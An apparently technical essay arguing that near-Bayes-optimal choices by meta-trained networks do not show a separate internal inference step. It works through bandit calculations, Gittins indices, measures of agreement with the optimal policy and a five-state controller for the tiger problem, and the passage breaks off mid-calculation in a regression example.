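# Why Bayes-optimal behavior does not imply a separate inference step inside an agent

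## The claim that optimal choices reveal an inner inference step

Some artificial agents adapt to a new task while carrying it out. Engineers train a neural network on a large family of related tasks, fix its weights, and then give it a new task from the same family. Its choices improve over a run of attempts, called an episode, because each choice depends on what happened earlier in the run. This way of training is usually called meta-learning. When the network is a transformer, the architecture of current language models, the earlier events are in its input, or context, and the adaptation is called in-context learning.

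According to Bayesian decision theory, an agent that is uncertain which task it faces can do no better on average than to form a probability distribution over the possible tasks, then choose the action that is best on average under that distribution. Some trained networks come so close to this limit that their choices are almost indistinguishable from those of the two-stage procedure. Even when a Bayesian model describes a network's behavior very well, it remains an open question whether one part of the network forms a belief and another part acts on it, though this is a natural inference.

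### A bandit with two arms

The two-armed bandit, named after the slot machine, is about the smallest problem in which the question arises. Each arm pays 1 or 0. At the start of an episode the environment draws a payout rate for each arm, uniformly between 0 and 1, and keeps both rates hidden and constant for twenty pulls. The pair of rates is the latent task, θ, and the distribution it comes from is the prior, p(θ). Everything the agent has seen and done so far in the episode is the history, h. Bayes' rule turns the prior and the history into the posterior, the probability distribution over latent tasks given the history:

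p(θ | h) = p(h | θ) · p(θ) / ∫ p(h | θ′) · p(θ′) dθ′

Here p(h | θ) is the probability of the observed payouts, for the arms the agent pulled, if the rates were θ. The pulls themselves are no evidence about the rates, since the agent chose them without access to θ. Averaging over the posterior gives the posterior predictive, the probability of the next observation:

p(r | h, a) = ∫ p(r | θ, a) · p(θ | h) dθ

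With uniform priors, the integral simplifies to (w + 1)/(w + l + 2), the probability that an arm with w wins and l losses wins on its next pull. The order of the wins and losses doesn't matter, so the four counts (wins and losses for each arm) are a sufficient statistic, a summary of the history that fixes the posterior. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) gives the formal criterion: once the summary is known, the distribution of the full history no longer depends on θ. Nineteen pulls can produce about 275 billion different histories but only 1,540 different sets of counts.

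Choosing well takes more than predicting well, because a pull also yields information for later pulls. Write Q(h, a) for the expected total payout from pulling arm a now and choosing optimally afterwards, and h′ for the history extended by that pull and its payout r. Then

Q(h, a) = Σ over r of p(r | h, a) · [ r + max over a′ of Q(h′, a′) ]

with the last term set to zero once the pulls run out. The best action after h is the one with the largest Q(h, a), and the Bayes-optimal policy takes it after every history. No other rule for choosing actions has a higher expected return when tasks come from the stated prior.

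Suppose two pulls remain, arm A has five wins and four losses, and arm B is untried. A's chance of winning is 6/11, about 0.55, and B's is 0.5. Starting with A gives 12/11, or about 1.09, expected wins. Starting with B gives 0.5 for the first pull. If B wins, its estimate rises to 2/3 and the agent pulls it again; if B loses, the agent switches to A. The total is 0.5 + 0.5 · 2/3 + 0.5 · 6/11, about 1.11, so the optimal choice is B, even though it looks worse. With one pull left, the optimal choice would be A. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, states the general result that the optimal policy selects actions both for their reward and for what they reveal about the domain.

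Theorists usually formulate this problem with an explicit belief. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) presents it as a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process, in which the "hyperstate" includes the current uncertainty about the task. The solution to this decision problem is the Bayes-optimal policy. The notation therefore separates forming a belief from choosing an action before anyone has examined a network. But the policy itself is a rule that assigns an action to each history, and using the posterior is only one way to derive that rule.

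### The argument and its two sources

Set out in steps, the tempting argument runs as follows.

1. Training rewards Bayes-optimal output. On tasks drawn from the prior, no agent that sees only the history can score better on average than one whose output matches the Bayesian calculation.
2. After training, this agent's output is nearly Bayes-optimal.
3. So the agent computes a posterior over latent tasks and then acts on it.

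Both premises are about which outputs follow which histories, but the conclusion is about how the agent produces those outputs from those histories. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that only an inner inference step could produce those outputs, or at least that nothing else is likely to. People who make the argument usually leave this premise out.

Much of its currency comes from work on language models. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, set out to explain why GPT-3, a model trained only to predict the next word of ordinary text, could pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, credits them with the first Bayesian reading of the phenomenon. They suppose that each training document has a hidden concept (being a short biography, say) which governs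 how its words follow one another. Formally, the concept sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between unseen states and emits a word from each. A prompt that lists people with their nationalities has one concept running through its examples, and the right continuation is

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) · p(concept | prompt) d(concept)

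which is a posterior predictive. Xie and colleagues prove that as examples accumulate, the weight on every wrong concept goes to zero, so long as each example carries more evidence about the concept than the awkward joins between examples destroy. In the limit the most probable output is the correct one.

The proof assumes that the language model fits its training distribution exactly. Given that assumption, the rest is a theorem about a distribution over text and does not involve any network. The paper accordingly says that the model "implicitly" infers a concept, and it describes learning as a result of Bayesian inference "without an explicit inference algorithm".

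Their experiments back the part about data. They trained transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of network that carries a running memory from one input to the next, on about ten million tokens of synthetic text generated from five concepts. Accuracy on prompts rose with the number of examples and with their length. It stayed flat when the training text had a single concept, and learning also failed when the transitions in the text were random or when the prompts came from concepts outside the five. Other results from the same experiments sit less well with the idea that a good fit brings a particular inner procedure with it. On one version of the data, transformers of 12 and 16 layers reached the same validation loss, 1.33, and prompt accuracies of 81% and 85%, with overlapping error ranges. An LSTM with a slightly worse loss, 1.35, scored 96%. Reordering the same four examples shifted a small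 transformer's accuracy by 10 to 40%. (The exact Bayesian predictor for this data need not be wholly indifferent to order, because the examples are not independent under the training distribution, so the last result is suggestive only.)

The other source, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019), covers agents that act as well as predict. It argues that networks with memory, trained across a distribution of tasks, end up behaving as if they had a probabilistic model. It says the networks perform Bayesian updates "under the hood", but without computing them explicitly. It does make a claim about the networks' internals, which is that their memory tracks sufficient statistics. To illustrate this, Ortega and colleagues trained a small LSTM to predict tosses of a coin with unknown bias. An ideal predictor moves through a grid of states, one for each pair of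 head and tail counts, so heads-then-tails and tails-then-heads lead to the same state. Plotted in two dimensions, the trained network's memory states formed a very similar grid. Ortega and colleagues caution that nothing in the training objective forces the memory to hold only the minimal summary, and that runs from different random starting points can produce different state machines. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) calls the claim about memory the "stronger, structural claim" and examines it separately from behavior.

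Later writers have been less careful to distinguish Bayes-optimal behavior from an inner inference step, or have had less need to. *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) cites Xie and colleagues and four other works for the view that in-context learning approximates Bayesian inference. The Decision-Pretrained Transformer, a network trained to predict the best action from a record of past ones, has a similar theoretical interpretation.

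### Why the best-scoring predictor is the Bayesian one

The first premise is a theorem with a short proof. In the case of prediction, training draws a latent task θ from the prior and generates observations from it, without ever giving θ to the network. At each point, training penalizes the network by −log q(x | h), where q(x | h) is the probability the network gave to the next observation x given the history h.

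Fix one history h and gather all the training episodes that begin with it. Different latent tasks produced them, since many tasks can give rise to the same opening, and the distribution of tasks within the group is p(θ | h). That is simply what conditional probability means. The observations that come next in the group therefore occur with the frequencies of the posterior predictive, p(x | h). The network must give one answer for the whole group, and its average penalty there is

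−Σ over x of p(x | h) · log q(x | h) = H(p) + KL(p ‖ q)

H(p), the entropy, measures how unpredictable the next observation is and does not depend on the network. KL(p ‖ q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the network's probabilities are from the true frequencies. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree, so the penalty is lowest when q(x | h) = p(x | h). The same holds for every other history, so the predictor with the lowest possible loss outputs the posterior predictive after every history.

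Bayes' rule enters through the way the training data are sampled. Among all training episodes in which an arm's first four pulls gave three wins and one loss, the fifth pull wins two times in three. A network that outputs 2/3 has matched a frequency in its training set. Ortega and colleagues similarly describe the samples as already "filtered according to Bayes rule" when the network receives them, and say that training turns a problem of probabilistic inference into one of curve fitting. They call the result amortized inference, meaning that training has prepared in advance an answer that would otherwise need a fresh Bayesian calculation.

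The reasoning is similar for actions. A network can be trained to estimate the return from each action by minimizing squared error. Its best estimate after history h is the mean return over all episodes that share h, which is the return averaged over the posterior. Ortega and colleagues combine these estimates with a policy that starts out nearly random and gradually shifts toward the action with the highest estimate. If training reaches its optimum, the policy is Bayes-optimal, even though no posterior was ever used as a training target.

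The theorem fixes the output only for histories that the training distribution can produce, as the proof in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021) makes explicit. Impossible histories don't affect the loss, and very rare ones barely do, which may be why Xie and colleagues, whose prompts were improbable as training text, found such different accuracies at nearly equal losses. The theorem also describes an ideal case. In *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026) list sufficient capacity, infinite data and perfect optimization as the conditions for a transformer to equal the posterior predictive, and note that these conditions fail in practice.

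### From the function to the mechanism

Even when the ideal holds, the theorem determines only a function from histories to outputs. It applies to any device that computes this function, including a table with one stored answer per history. This generality makes the result useful, but it also means the result cannot identify the mechanism that produced the behavior.

In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) prove the theorem, call it "architecture-agnostic", and state that their own claim concerns the input-output function. Elsewhere, however, they argue from optimal output to an inner process, writing that close agreement with the exact answer is "strong evidence for Bayesian computation". In one of their tasks, each sequence is built from a hidden random one-to-one pairing of twenty inputs with twenty outputs, and a small transformer must predict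 the partner of each new input. Its predictions differed from the exact posterior predictive by less than a thousandth of a nat on average (a nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits). There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible pairings, so the network cannot have memorized them, and they conclude that the task enforces true elimination of hypotheses.

Agarwal and colleagues' formula shows that, for a new input in their task, Bayes' rule reduces to giving equal probability to every output that has not yet appeared. A network can do that by crossing symbols off a list of twenty. One reader will call the list a compact posterior over pairings, and another will say that the network never evaluated any pairings. Closer numerical agreement between the network's outputs and Bayes' rule would not settle this dispute. Agarwal and colleagues also study the network's internal geometry, which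 is the right kind of evidence for settling it.

Studies of networks' internals have found more than one kind of mechanism. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) traces four circuits, each of which emulates a different Bayes predictor. One pools the sequence almost evenly to get the frequency of each symbol, and the next layer maps those frequencies directly to the output scores. Another starts from the same pooled frequencies, combines them with the current symbol and retrieves a memorized transition matrix, which looks much more like identifying the task and then predicting.

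Outputs may also not be enough to determine which posterior the network holds, if it holds one. Someone certain that a coin is fair and someone with no idea of its bias both give heads a probability of one half on the next toss. Aswadi and colleagues make this point against studies that compare a transformer's predictions with those of reference posteriors. They instead have the model generate long continuations and recover a distribution over tasks from those. This makes better use of outputs, but they still describe the recovered distribution as the belief the network has "internalized", even though the method uses only text the network generates.

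### What would count as a separable inference step

The argument's conclusion must be definite enough that it could be false. This report therefore uses its own working definition, which does not appear in any of the papers named above. An agent has a separable inference step if it meets three conditions.

1. Some internal variable b carries the posterior in readable form. A fixed, simple readout recovers p(θ | h) from b, at least approximately, without going back over the individual events of the episode.
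2. The history affects the action only through b. Two histories that leave b the same lead to the same behavior, and altering b alters the action accordingly.
3. The same b serves again when the rewards or the question change, and only what lies downstream of it has to differ.

In symbols, b = f(h) and the action is g(b, u), where u stands for the current rewards or question and f does not depend on u. (In tasks richer than a bandit, g may also take in what the agent observes at the present moment.)

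In the bandit, b could be the four counts, or any encoding from which one can easily read them. If arm B's payout doubles, or the agent has to give the probability that arm A's rate exceeds 0.9, an agent with a separable step already has the information it needs in b, but an agent whose memory holds only a running preference between the arms, tuned to payouts of 1, does not, even if that preference has worked well so far. The condition can be tested fairly even on a network that was never trained with changed rewards, because an experimenter can leave f alone and fit a new g.

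An amortized network can meet all three conditions without multiplying a prior by a likelihood. It can produce b in one pass, using whatever arithmetic it learned in training. The conditions rule out a variable that tracks the posterior while the action depends on something else, and a variable so specific to one reward scheme that it cannot be used to answer any other question.

Some agents are designed with part of this structure. *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses VariBAD, a method that represents the agent's belief as a single latent vector and passes that vector to the policy along with the state of the environment. In such an agent, we know where to look for b, but we still have to check how accurately the vector represents the posterior. A transformer or LSTM trained only on its final output has no part labeled as the belief.

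Most looser definitions of a separable step exclude nothing. Suppose the term meant only that the agent passes through some internal state and then acts on that state. Any policy would qualify, even one that always pulls the left arm, because the state could be the whole history and the second stage could be the policy itself. The recurrent networks that Mikulik and colleagues study would also qualify, trained or not, because with any fixed weights and a fixed initial state, such a network updates a state and emits an output. Requiring the state to determine the posterior does not help, because the whole history determines the posterior by Bayes' rule, and a transformer has the whole history in its context. The whole history also meets the conditions about the only route and about reuse without effort. The first condition therefore does not allow the readout to go back over the episode, since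 the readout could then do all the inference itself.

Another way to weaken the term is to make it purely behavioral. Chen and colleagues define a Bayesian posterior sampler by its action probabilities alone, and state that the definition requires no explicit posterior inside the transformer. Falck and colleagues cite a theorem of de Finetti's: if a model gives a sequence of observations the same probability in any order (an exchangeable sequence), then its predictions have the form of a posterior average, and one can view them as "implicit Bayesian inference". Both are sound definitions of Bayesian behavior, with the merit that a model's outputs can show it doesn't meet them. If "computes a posterior" meant only this, the argument from optimal choices to computing a posterior would be valid, but its conclusion would just repeat its premise about outputs.

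## Measuring how close an agent's choices are to Bayes-optimal

Measuring how close an agent is to Bayes-optimal requires the optimal policy for comparison, and for most tasks nobody can compute that policy. Studies therefore rely on small tasks, often bandits, in which the best action after any history can be calculated. Even in these tasks, an agent can be close to optimal by one measure and far from it by another.

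### Computing the reference

The recursion for Q in the first section can also be used to compute the optimal policy. With one pull left, the best arm is the one more likely to win. Given that answer for every possible set of counts, the recursion yields the value of each arm with two pulls left, then with three, and so on back to the start of the episode. This method, called dynamic programming, needs little computation here because it works on counts instead of histories. In the twenty-pull bandit, there are 8,855 sets of counts at which the agent may have to choose, and the optimal policy lists the best arm for each.

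With h pulls and n arms, the number of sets of counts grows as h to the power 2n, so *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, calls the method intractable. This is too pessimistic for two arms. Jacko's *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) lists the supposed intractability among the field's myths. On a computer with 32 GB of memory, his program could store the optimal action for every set of counts in episodes of up to 1,440 pulls.

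With more arms, the usual shortcut is the Gittins index, a number that one calculates for each arm separately. Suppose a player pays a fixed fee for every pull of a single arm and may stop at any time after the first pull. The index is the highest fee at which the player does not lose money on average. *Approximation Algorithms for Bayesian Multi-Armed Bandit Problems* (2013) gives an equivalent definition as a rate of payout per pull:

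index = max over stopping rules of E[payout before stopping] / E[number of pulls before stopping]

With discounting, both expectations become discounted sums. The index policy pulls whichever arm has the highest index. The computation it requires grows only in proportion to the number of arms, according to *Reinforcement Learning for Markovian Bandits* (2021). When rewards are 1 or 0, one can look up the index values in a precomputed table (*Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, 2017).

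Lattimore (2015), in *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits*, names two situations in which the index policy is exactly Bayes-optimal. In one, the episode never ends and each later payout counts for a constant fraction of the one before (geometric discounting). In the other, there are two arms and the agent already knows the expected payout of one of them. Elsewhere the policy can go wrong, as it does in the first section's example, with two pulls left, five wins and four losses for arm A, and arm B untried. For either arm the best stopping rule is to pull once, then again only after a win. The indices are

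A: (6/11 + 6/11 · 7/12) / (1 + 6/11) = 0.559

B: (1/2 + 1/2 · 2/3) / (1 + 1/2) = 0.556

so the index policy pulls A, although the optimal choice is B. In an episode that ends, each pull of A uses up time in which a discovery about B could have paid off, and an index calculated for each arm alone takes no account of that.

Such errors tend to be small. *On Bayesian index policies for sequential resource allocation* (2016) compares the two policies on a two-armed bandit with episodes of up to 70 pulls and reports that their average regret is very close. Lattimore found similar behavior over 2,000 pulls with normally distributed payouts. The index policy is therefore a reasonable approximation to the Bayes-optimal policy, but when an agent's choice differs from it, the agent's choice may be the correct one. Mikulik and colleagues used Gittins indices as the reference for episodes of twenty pulls,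 which the theorem does not strictly cover. The approximation does not carry over to contextual bandits, where the agent sees information relevant to which arm is better before each pull.

### A policy that never explores

Now give an agent two pulls, with a uniform prior on arm A's payout rate and the knowledge that arm B pays 0.55. If it pulls A first, it wins half the time. After a win its estimate for A rises to 2/3 and it stays with A; after a loss it moves to B. The expected total is

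0.5 + 0.5 · 2/3 + 0.5 · 0.55 = 1.108

Pulling B twice gives 1.100. Exploring is optimal, and the index policy also explores, because A's index is 5/9 (about 0.556), just above B's rate of 0.55. The index policy is exact here because the agent knows B's rate. But a policy that never explores falls short of the optimum by less than 1%.

At least two very different agents have exactly that shortfall. A greedy agent updates its estimate of A after every pull and pulls whichever arm currently looks better. A fixed agent always pulls B.

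| History so far | Optimal | Greedy | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | B |
| A won | A | A | B |
| A lost | B | B | B |
| B won | B | B | B |
| B lost | B | B | B |
| Expected wins | 1.108 | 1.100 | 1.100 |

When they choose their own actions, the greedy agent and the fixed agent both pull B twice in every episode. The greedy agent may well keep a posterior over A's payout rate, while the fixed agent ignores the history, but observing their play can't show which agent is which. In this example, near-optimal return isn't enough to identify an agent's policy, much less the mechanism behind it.

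Whether pulling B first is a mistake depends on the objective. If the second payout counts for less than 6/7 of the first, the possible gain from exploring no longer makes up for A's lower chance on the first pull, and never exploring becomes optimal. The reference therefore has to use the same prior, episode length and discounting as the agent's training. It is the best policy only on average over that prior, so an agent can beat it on a few hand-picked tasks. When Jacko fixed the payout rates at 0.1 and 0.3, a simpler rule, which chooses each pull as if it were the last to provide information, had lower regret than the Bayes-optimal policy.

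### Return, agreement and distance

Write V(h) for the largest Q(h, a), the value of playing optimally from h onward. An agent that takes action a after h gives up V(h) − Q(h, a). Adding up these losses over an episode, and averaging over the episodes the agent plays, gives its shortfall exactly:

optimal return − agent's return = E[ Σ over pulls of ( V(h) − Q(h, a) ) ]

Expected return weights each error by how often the agent makes it and how much reward it loses. Errors that lose little reward hardly affect expected return, and errors the agent would make only after histories it never reaches don't affect it at all.

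Many papers report regret, the return an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. An agent that has to learn the payout rates cannot avoid some regret, so the relevant figure is how far its regret exceeds the optimal policy's. This excess is the same shortfall as before, but it can be a quite different percentage when measured against regret instead of return. In the two-pull example, a player who knew A's rate would average 1.3025 wins. The optimal policy's regret is then 0.194 and the never-exploring policy's is 0.2025, about 4% more. The gap in return looks so small partly because pulling arms at random already earns 95% of the optimum. On a scale where random play scores 0 and optimal play scores 1, never exploring scores 0.86.

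The effect is stronger in long episodes. Jacko calculated that over 3,000 pulls, a player who knew both rates would win about 2,000 times, and the optimal policy's average regret would be around 5 wins. A policy with twice that regret would still collect 99.7% of the optimal return.

Small gaps also take many simulated episodes to measure. In the two-pull example, each policy would need about 60,000 episodes before the difference of 0.008 reached twice its standard error. Jacko recommends calculating a policy's return exactly, using the same kind of backward recursion that finds the optimal policy. This is feasible for a network when the task is short enough to query the network after every possible history.

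Action agreement is the share of histories at which the agent's most probable action matches the optimal one. It counts errors that lose little reward as full mismatches. The agents that never explore, for example, match the optimal policy on only half of their pulls. Agreement can also be too strict when several policies are optimal. If arm B has an expected reward of exactly 5/9 per pull, pulling it twice and trying A first both have an expected total reward of 10/9, but the two policies differ on the first action. In the twenty-pull bandit, every episode starts with a tie because the arms are interchangeable before the first pull. Because of such ties, Mikulik and colleagues compared their bandit agents by reward instead of by action probabilities. Another way to handle ties is to accept any action with the highest value and list near-ties separately. Even then, agreement treats an error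 that loses a thousandth of a win like one that loses half a win, and it gives an agent that puts 51% probability on the best arm the same credit as one that puts 99% on it.

Comparing action probabilities shows when an agent only slightly favors the best action. The usual measure is total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two policies' action probabilities after a given history. With two arms, this is the absolute difference in the probability of pulling A, so an agent that pulls the best arm 51% of the time is 0.49 away from a policy that always pulls it. The measure matters most when the reference policy itself randomizes, as Thompson sampling does by drawing one latent task from the posterior and taking the best action for that task. But when two arms are equal at the start of an episode, any split between them is optimal, and an agent that always starts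 with the left arm is still 0.5 away from a reference that tosses a coin. It is safer to report the total probability the agent puts on non-optimal actions, which equals its distance from the nearest optimal policy.

An agent's distance from the optimal policy does not measure how much return it loses. Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, prove that if two policies are close on the histories one of them generates, their returns are also close. But policies with close returns can be far apart. On its first pull, the never-exploring agent is as far from the optimal policy as possible, yet it earns 99% of the optimal return.

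A study should report all three measures, since each misses something that another detects. High agreement with a noticeable loss of return suggests that the agent makes a few mistakes that each lose a lot of return. When agreement is poor but the loss is tiny, either the agent's errors have little effect on return or it is following a different policy that does almost as well on this task, and the next step is to find out which.

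### Choosing the histories

All of these figures are averages, and they depend as much on the choice of histories as on the choice of measure. Most histories make the choice between arms easy. If one arm has won nine times out of ten and the other once in eight, almost any sensible rule picks the first, so an average over ordinary episodes mostly measures agreement on easy choices.

The informative histories are those where candidate policies choose different actions. In the twenty-pull bandit, one can compute the choices of the optimal policy, the greedy policy and any other candidate at all 8,855 sets of counts, and keep the sets where the choices differ and are not near-ties. Each set should be tested with its wins and losses in several orders, since the order may change a network's response. Wu and colleagues find such histories by exact search and fix the test set before they examine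 the trained model, so that the model's answers cannot influence the selection.

Some of the test histories have to be ones the agent would not produce by its own play. In the table above, the greedy agent and the fixed one choose differently only in the row where A has won, and neither ever reaches that row on its own. An experimenter can test them on it by adding a pull of A and a win to each agent's history, as if the agent had made the pull, and then observing its next choice. The Bayes-optimal choice is still well defined, because the posterior depends on the payouts and not on who chose the pulls.

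A failure on such a history is harder to interpret than a pass. If the agent trained only on episodes it played itself, training never corrected its responses to histories it avoided, so a wrong choice there is not evidence that it plays badly in its own episodes. The wrong choice is weak evidence against a general-purpose inference step, which should handle imposed pulls as well as chosen ones. However, an inference step learned only for familiar histories could fail in the same way.

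### Exact agreement on every history

A bandit with six pulls has only 1,365 histories at which the agent must choose. Suppose an experimenter tests a network on all of them, and it puts all its probability on an optimal arm every time. Its return is then exactly optimal, its agreement is complete, and its distance from the nearest optimal policy is zero. Observing more of its choices on this task could add no further evidence.

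The experiment has then determined the agent's function from histories to actions, but many different posteriors are consistent with that function because a choice depends only on which arm has the higher value. In the two-pull example, an agent with the right posterior estimates A's chance at 2/3 after one win. An agent that started from the same estimate of 0.5 but moved to 0.95 after a win and 0.05 after a loss would make the same choice at all five histories. So would any agent whose estimate rises above 0.65 after a win and drops by a matching amount after a loss.

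A network can also agree exactly with the Bayes-optimal choices without retaining the information a posterior requires. Before the last of six pulls there are 56 possible sets of counts, but the optimal choice depends only on which arm is now more likely to win. A network whose internal state by then recorded only that arm would still choose optimally, but nobody could recover the posterior from that state. The table of stored answers from the first section, which has 1,365 entries here, would also make every optimal choice.

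## Policies that make the same choices without computing a posterior

Small machines can choose optimally without computing a posterior, including one with only five states. They are harder to dismiss as a rival explanation than a table with one stored answer per history, which grows so fast with the length of the episode that nobody expects to find one inside a trained network.

### The tiger problem

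*Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an agent facing two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with a reward. At each step the agent can open a door or listen. Opening the safe door scores 10, opening the tiger's door scores −100, and listening scores −1. Listening produces a report of "left" or "right", which matches the tiger's side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the tiger moves to a random side and the game continues.

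The tiger problem is a small partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a decision problem in which the agent gets only imperfect evidence about a hidden state. Here the latent task is the tiger's location. Suppose a payoff counts 0.95 times as much as the same payoff one step earlier.

By Bayes' rule, every "left" report multiplies the odds that the tiger is on the left by 0.85/0.15, about 5.67, and every "right" report divides them by the same number. Opposite reports cancel out. The posterior therefore depends only on the lead k, the number of reports for the leading side minus the number for the other side since the last door opened. The probability that the tiger is on the leading side is

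p = 0.85^k / (0.85^k + 0.15^k)

and opening the other door has an expected immediate payoff of 10p − 100(1 − p), or 110p − 100. That is −6.5 at a lead of one and about +6.7 at a lead of two.

A positive payoff isn't enough to make opening optimal, since one more report might make it safer still. To check, write V₀, V₁ and V₂ for the expected discounted totals at leads of 0, 1 and 2 if the agent opens a door whenever the lead reaches two:

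V₀ = −1 + 0.95 · V₁

V₁ = −1 + 0.95 · (0.745 · V₂ + 0.255 · V₀)

V₂ = 6.68 + 0.95 · V₀

The chance that a second report agrees with the first is 0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745. The solution is V₀ = 19.37, V₁ = 21.44 and V₂ = 25.08. The table compares each action's total value, assuming the agent follows the rule afterwards.

| Lead | Posterior for the leading side | Immediate payoff of opening | Total value of opening | Total value of listening |
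|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 | −26.6 | 19.4 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 11.9 | 21.4 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 6.7 | 25.1 | 24.4 |

The rule picks the better action in every row. At leads of three or more, the posterior is already above 0.99, and listening again would lose more reward than it could gain. No single departure from the rule improves the expected return, which is enough to prove the rule optimal in a discounted problem. An agent that opened a door after a single report would average −73.6, one that waited for a lead of three would average 16.3, and one that listened forever would lose 20.

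### A counter with five states

To follow this rule, an agent needs to track only the lead, and only in the range from two for the right to two for the left. The whole agent therefore fits in a table, where leads for the left are positive.

| State | Action | Next state after "left" | Next state after "right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Open left door | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Listen | 0 | −2 |
| 0 | Listen | +1 | −1 |
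| +1 | Listen | +2 | 0 |
| +2 | Open right door | 0 | 0 |

(In Kaelbling and colleagues' version the agent also gets a report after opening a door, but it is pure noise, so both columns lead back to 0.)

An agent could instead have two components, as in Kaelbling and colleagues' general design for a POMDP agent. A state estimator updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, and a policy opens a door once the posterior passes 0.95. This agent and the counter take the same action after every sequence of reports that either can receive in its own play. But the counter contains no probabilities and does no multiplication or division. It also leaves out the accuracy of the reports and the size of the payoffs, which mattered only when someone chose two as the lead at which to open a door.

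To make that choice, Kaelbling and colleagues ran dynamic programming over the whole range of posteriors, with more and more steps remaining, until the structure of the solution stopped changing. They then redrew the solution as a "plan graph", whose nodes are actions and whose arrows are observations, and removed the nodes that an agent starting from complete uncertainty never reaches. The remaining graph gives the rule to keep listening until one side is two reports ahead. They write that an agent can use such a graph to select actions "without any explicit representation of the belief state". The agent needs only a pointer to the current node.

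One can also find the rule without using a posterior at any stage. Someone who had never heard of Bayes' rule could play a few thousand games with each possible lead and keep the one with the highest average total. Meuleau, Kim and colleagues (2013) automate a search of this general kind, using algorithms that look for the best policy graph of a limited size without using the value of the optimal Bayesian solution. Training a network on reward alone is arguably closer to such a search than to Kaelbling and colleagues' derivation.

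Controllers this small are not always available. When reports are only 65% accurate, Kaelbling and colleagues find that the agent needs a lead of five, so the counter grows to eleven states. They know of no general limit on how large the graph can become for a problem of a given size. Hansen (2013) notes in *Solving POMDPs by Searching in Policy Space* that some POMDPs have no optimal finite-state controller, although finite controllers can get arbitrarily close to optimal. Five of his nine test problems had small optimal controllers. On the others, his algorithm built controllers with up to several hundred states without reaching the optimum. Tasks of a fixed length always have an optimal finite controller, but it may be about as large as the table of histories. A compact rule is therefore a more plausible rival explanation for some tasks than for others, and an experimenter should work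 out the smallest one available before ruling it out.

### Is the counter a belief under another name?

One could object that the counter may perform inference in different symbols, since knowing its state is as good as knowing the posterior. Its five states correspond one to one with five posterior probabilities that the tiger is on the left: 0.03, 0.15, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.97. Kaelbling and colleagues call the current node "a sufficient representation of the current belief".

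The counter meets the first two of the three conditions for a separable inference step given in the first section. It meets the first for every history it produces by its own play, because a five-entry lookup table recovers the posterior from its state. It meets the second because the reports affect its action only through the state. If an experimenter changes the state from +2 to 0, the counter listens instead of opening a door.

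The counter fails the third condition, that the same internal variable should still work when the rewards change. Suppose the penalty for opening the tiger's door rises until the agent should wait for a lead of three before opening a door. An experimenter may fit a new action rule but may not change the update rule. The counter's update rule resets +2 to 0 after any report, because under the old rewards the agent always opened a door at +2. If a new action rule made the agent listen at +2 instead, the next report would erase the evidence it had gathered.

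A counter without an upper limit would meet all three conditions. It would go on to +3 and +4 if the agent kept listening, and one could calculate the posterior from any lead. The objection is therefore right about the unlimited counter, even though that counter, like the five-state one, contains no probabilities. The two counters behave identically in the original problem, so observing an agent there cannot show whether it contains the unlimited counter, which has a separable inference step, or the five-state counter, which does not.

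The one-to-one match is also weaker evidence than it looks. With the same payoffs and discount, a lead of two is optimal whether the reports are 90% or 95% accurate, but the same five states correspond to different posteriors. At leads of one and two, the posteriors are 0.90 and 0.988 in the first case and 0.95 and 0.997 in the second. The counter doesn't determine which set is right, so whoever writes the lookup list has to supply the accuracy.

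Even the number of memory states depends on how the controller is built. *My Brain is Full* (2013) distinguishes finite-state controllers, in which memory states are tightly linked to actions, from policies that can loosen the link. If the tiger agent may choose its action from its memory and the latest report together, three memory states are enough. In +1, one more "left" report makes it open the right door and return to 0, so it never has a state for the posterior of 0.97. A controller can also have more states than there are posteriors. *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (2014) notes that an agent using a controller may reach the same belief twice and be in a different internal state each time. The tiger counter would do this if it had one middle state for a fresh start and another for reports that have canceled out.

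### Two ways to calculate one prediction

The same ambiguity arises when an agent only predicts. Suppose it has seen two examples, x = 1 with y = 1 and x = 2 with y = 3, and must predict y for a new case with x = 2. It assumes that y equals an unknown slope w times x, plus noise. Its prior for w is normal, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. The Bayesian prediction then matches that of ridge regression, a version of least squares that penalizes large slopes.

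The first method estimates the slope. The posterior for w is normal, with mean

(1 · 1 + 2 · 3) / (1² + 2² + 1) = 7/6

and variance 1/6. Multiplying the mean by the new x gives 2 · 7/6, or 2.33.

The second method estimates no slope. It keeps the two examples and decides how much weight to give each one's y. Define the similarity of two inputs as their product, so that the new case has a similarity of 2 to the first example and 4 to the second. These numbers can't serve as weights directly, because the examples are also similar to each other and partly repeat the same information. The weights a₁ and a₂ instead solve

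2 · a₁ + 2 · a₂ = 2

2 · a₁ + 5 · a₂ = 4

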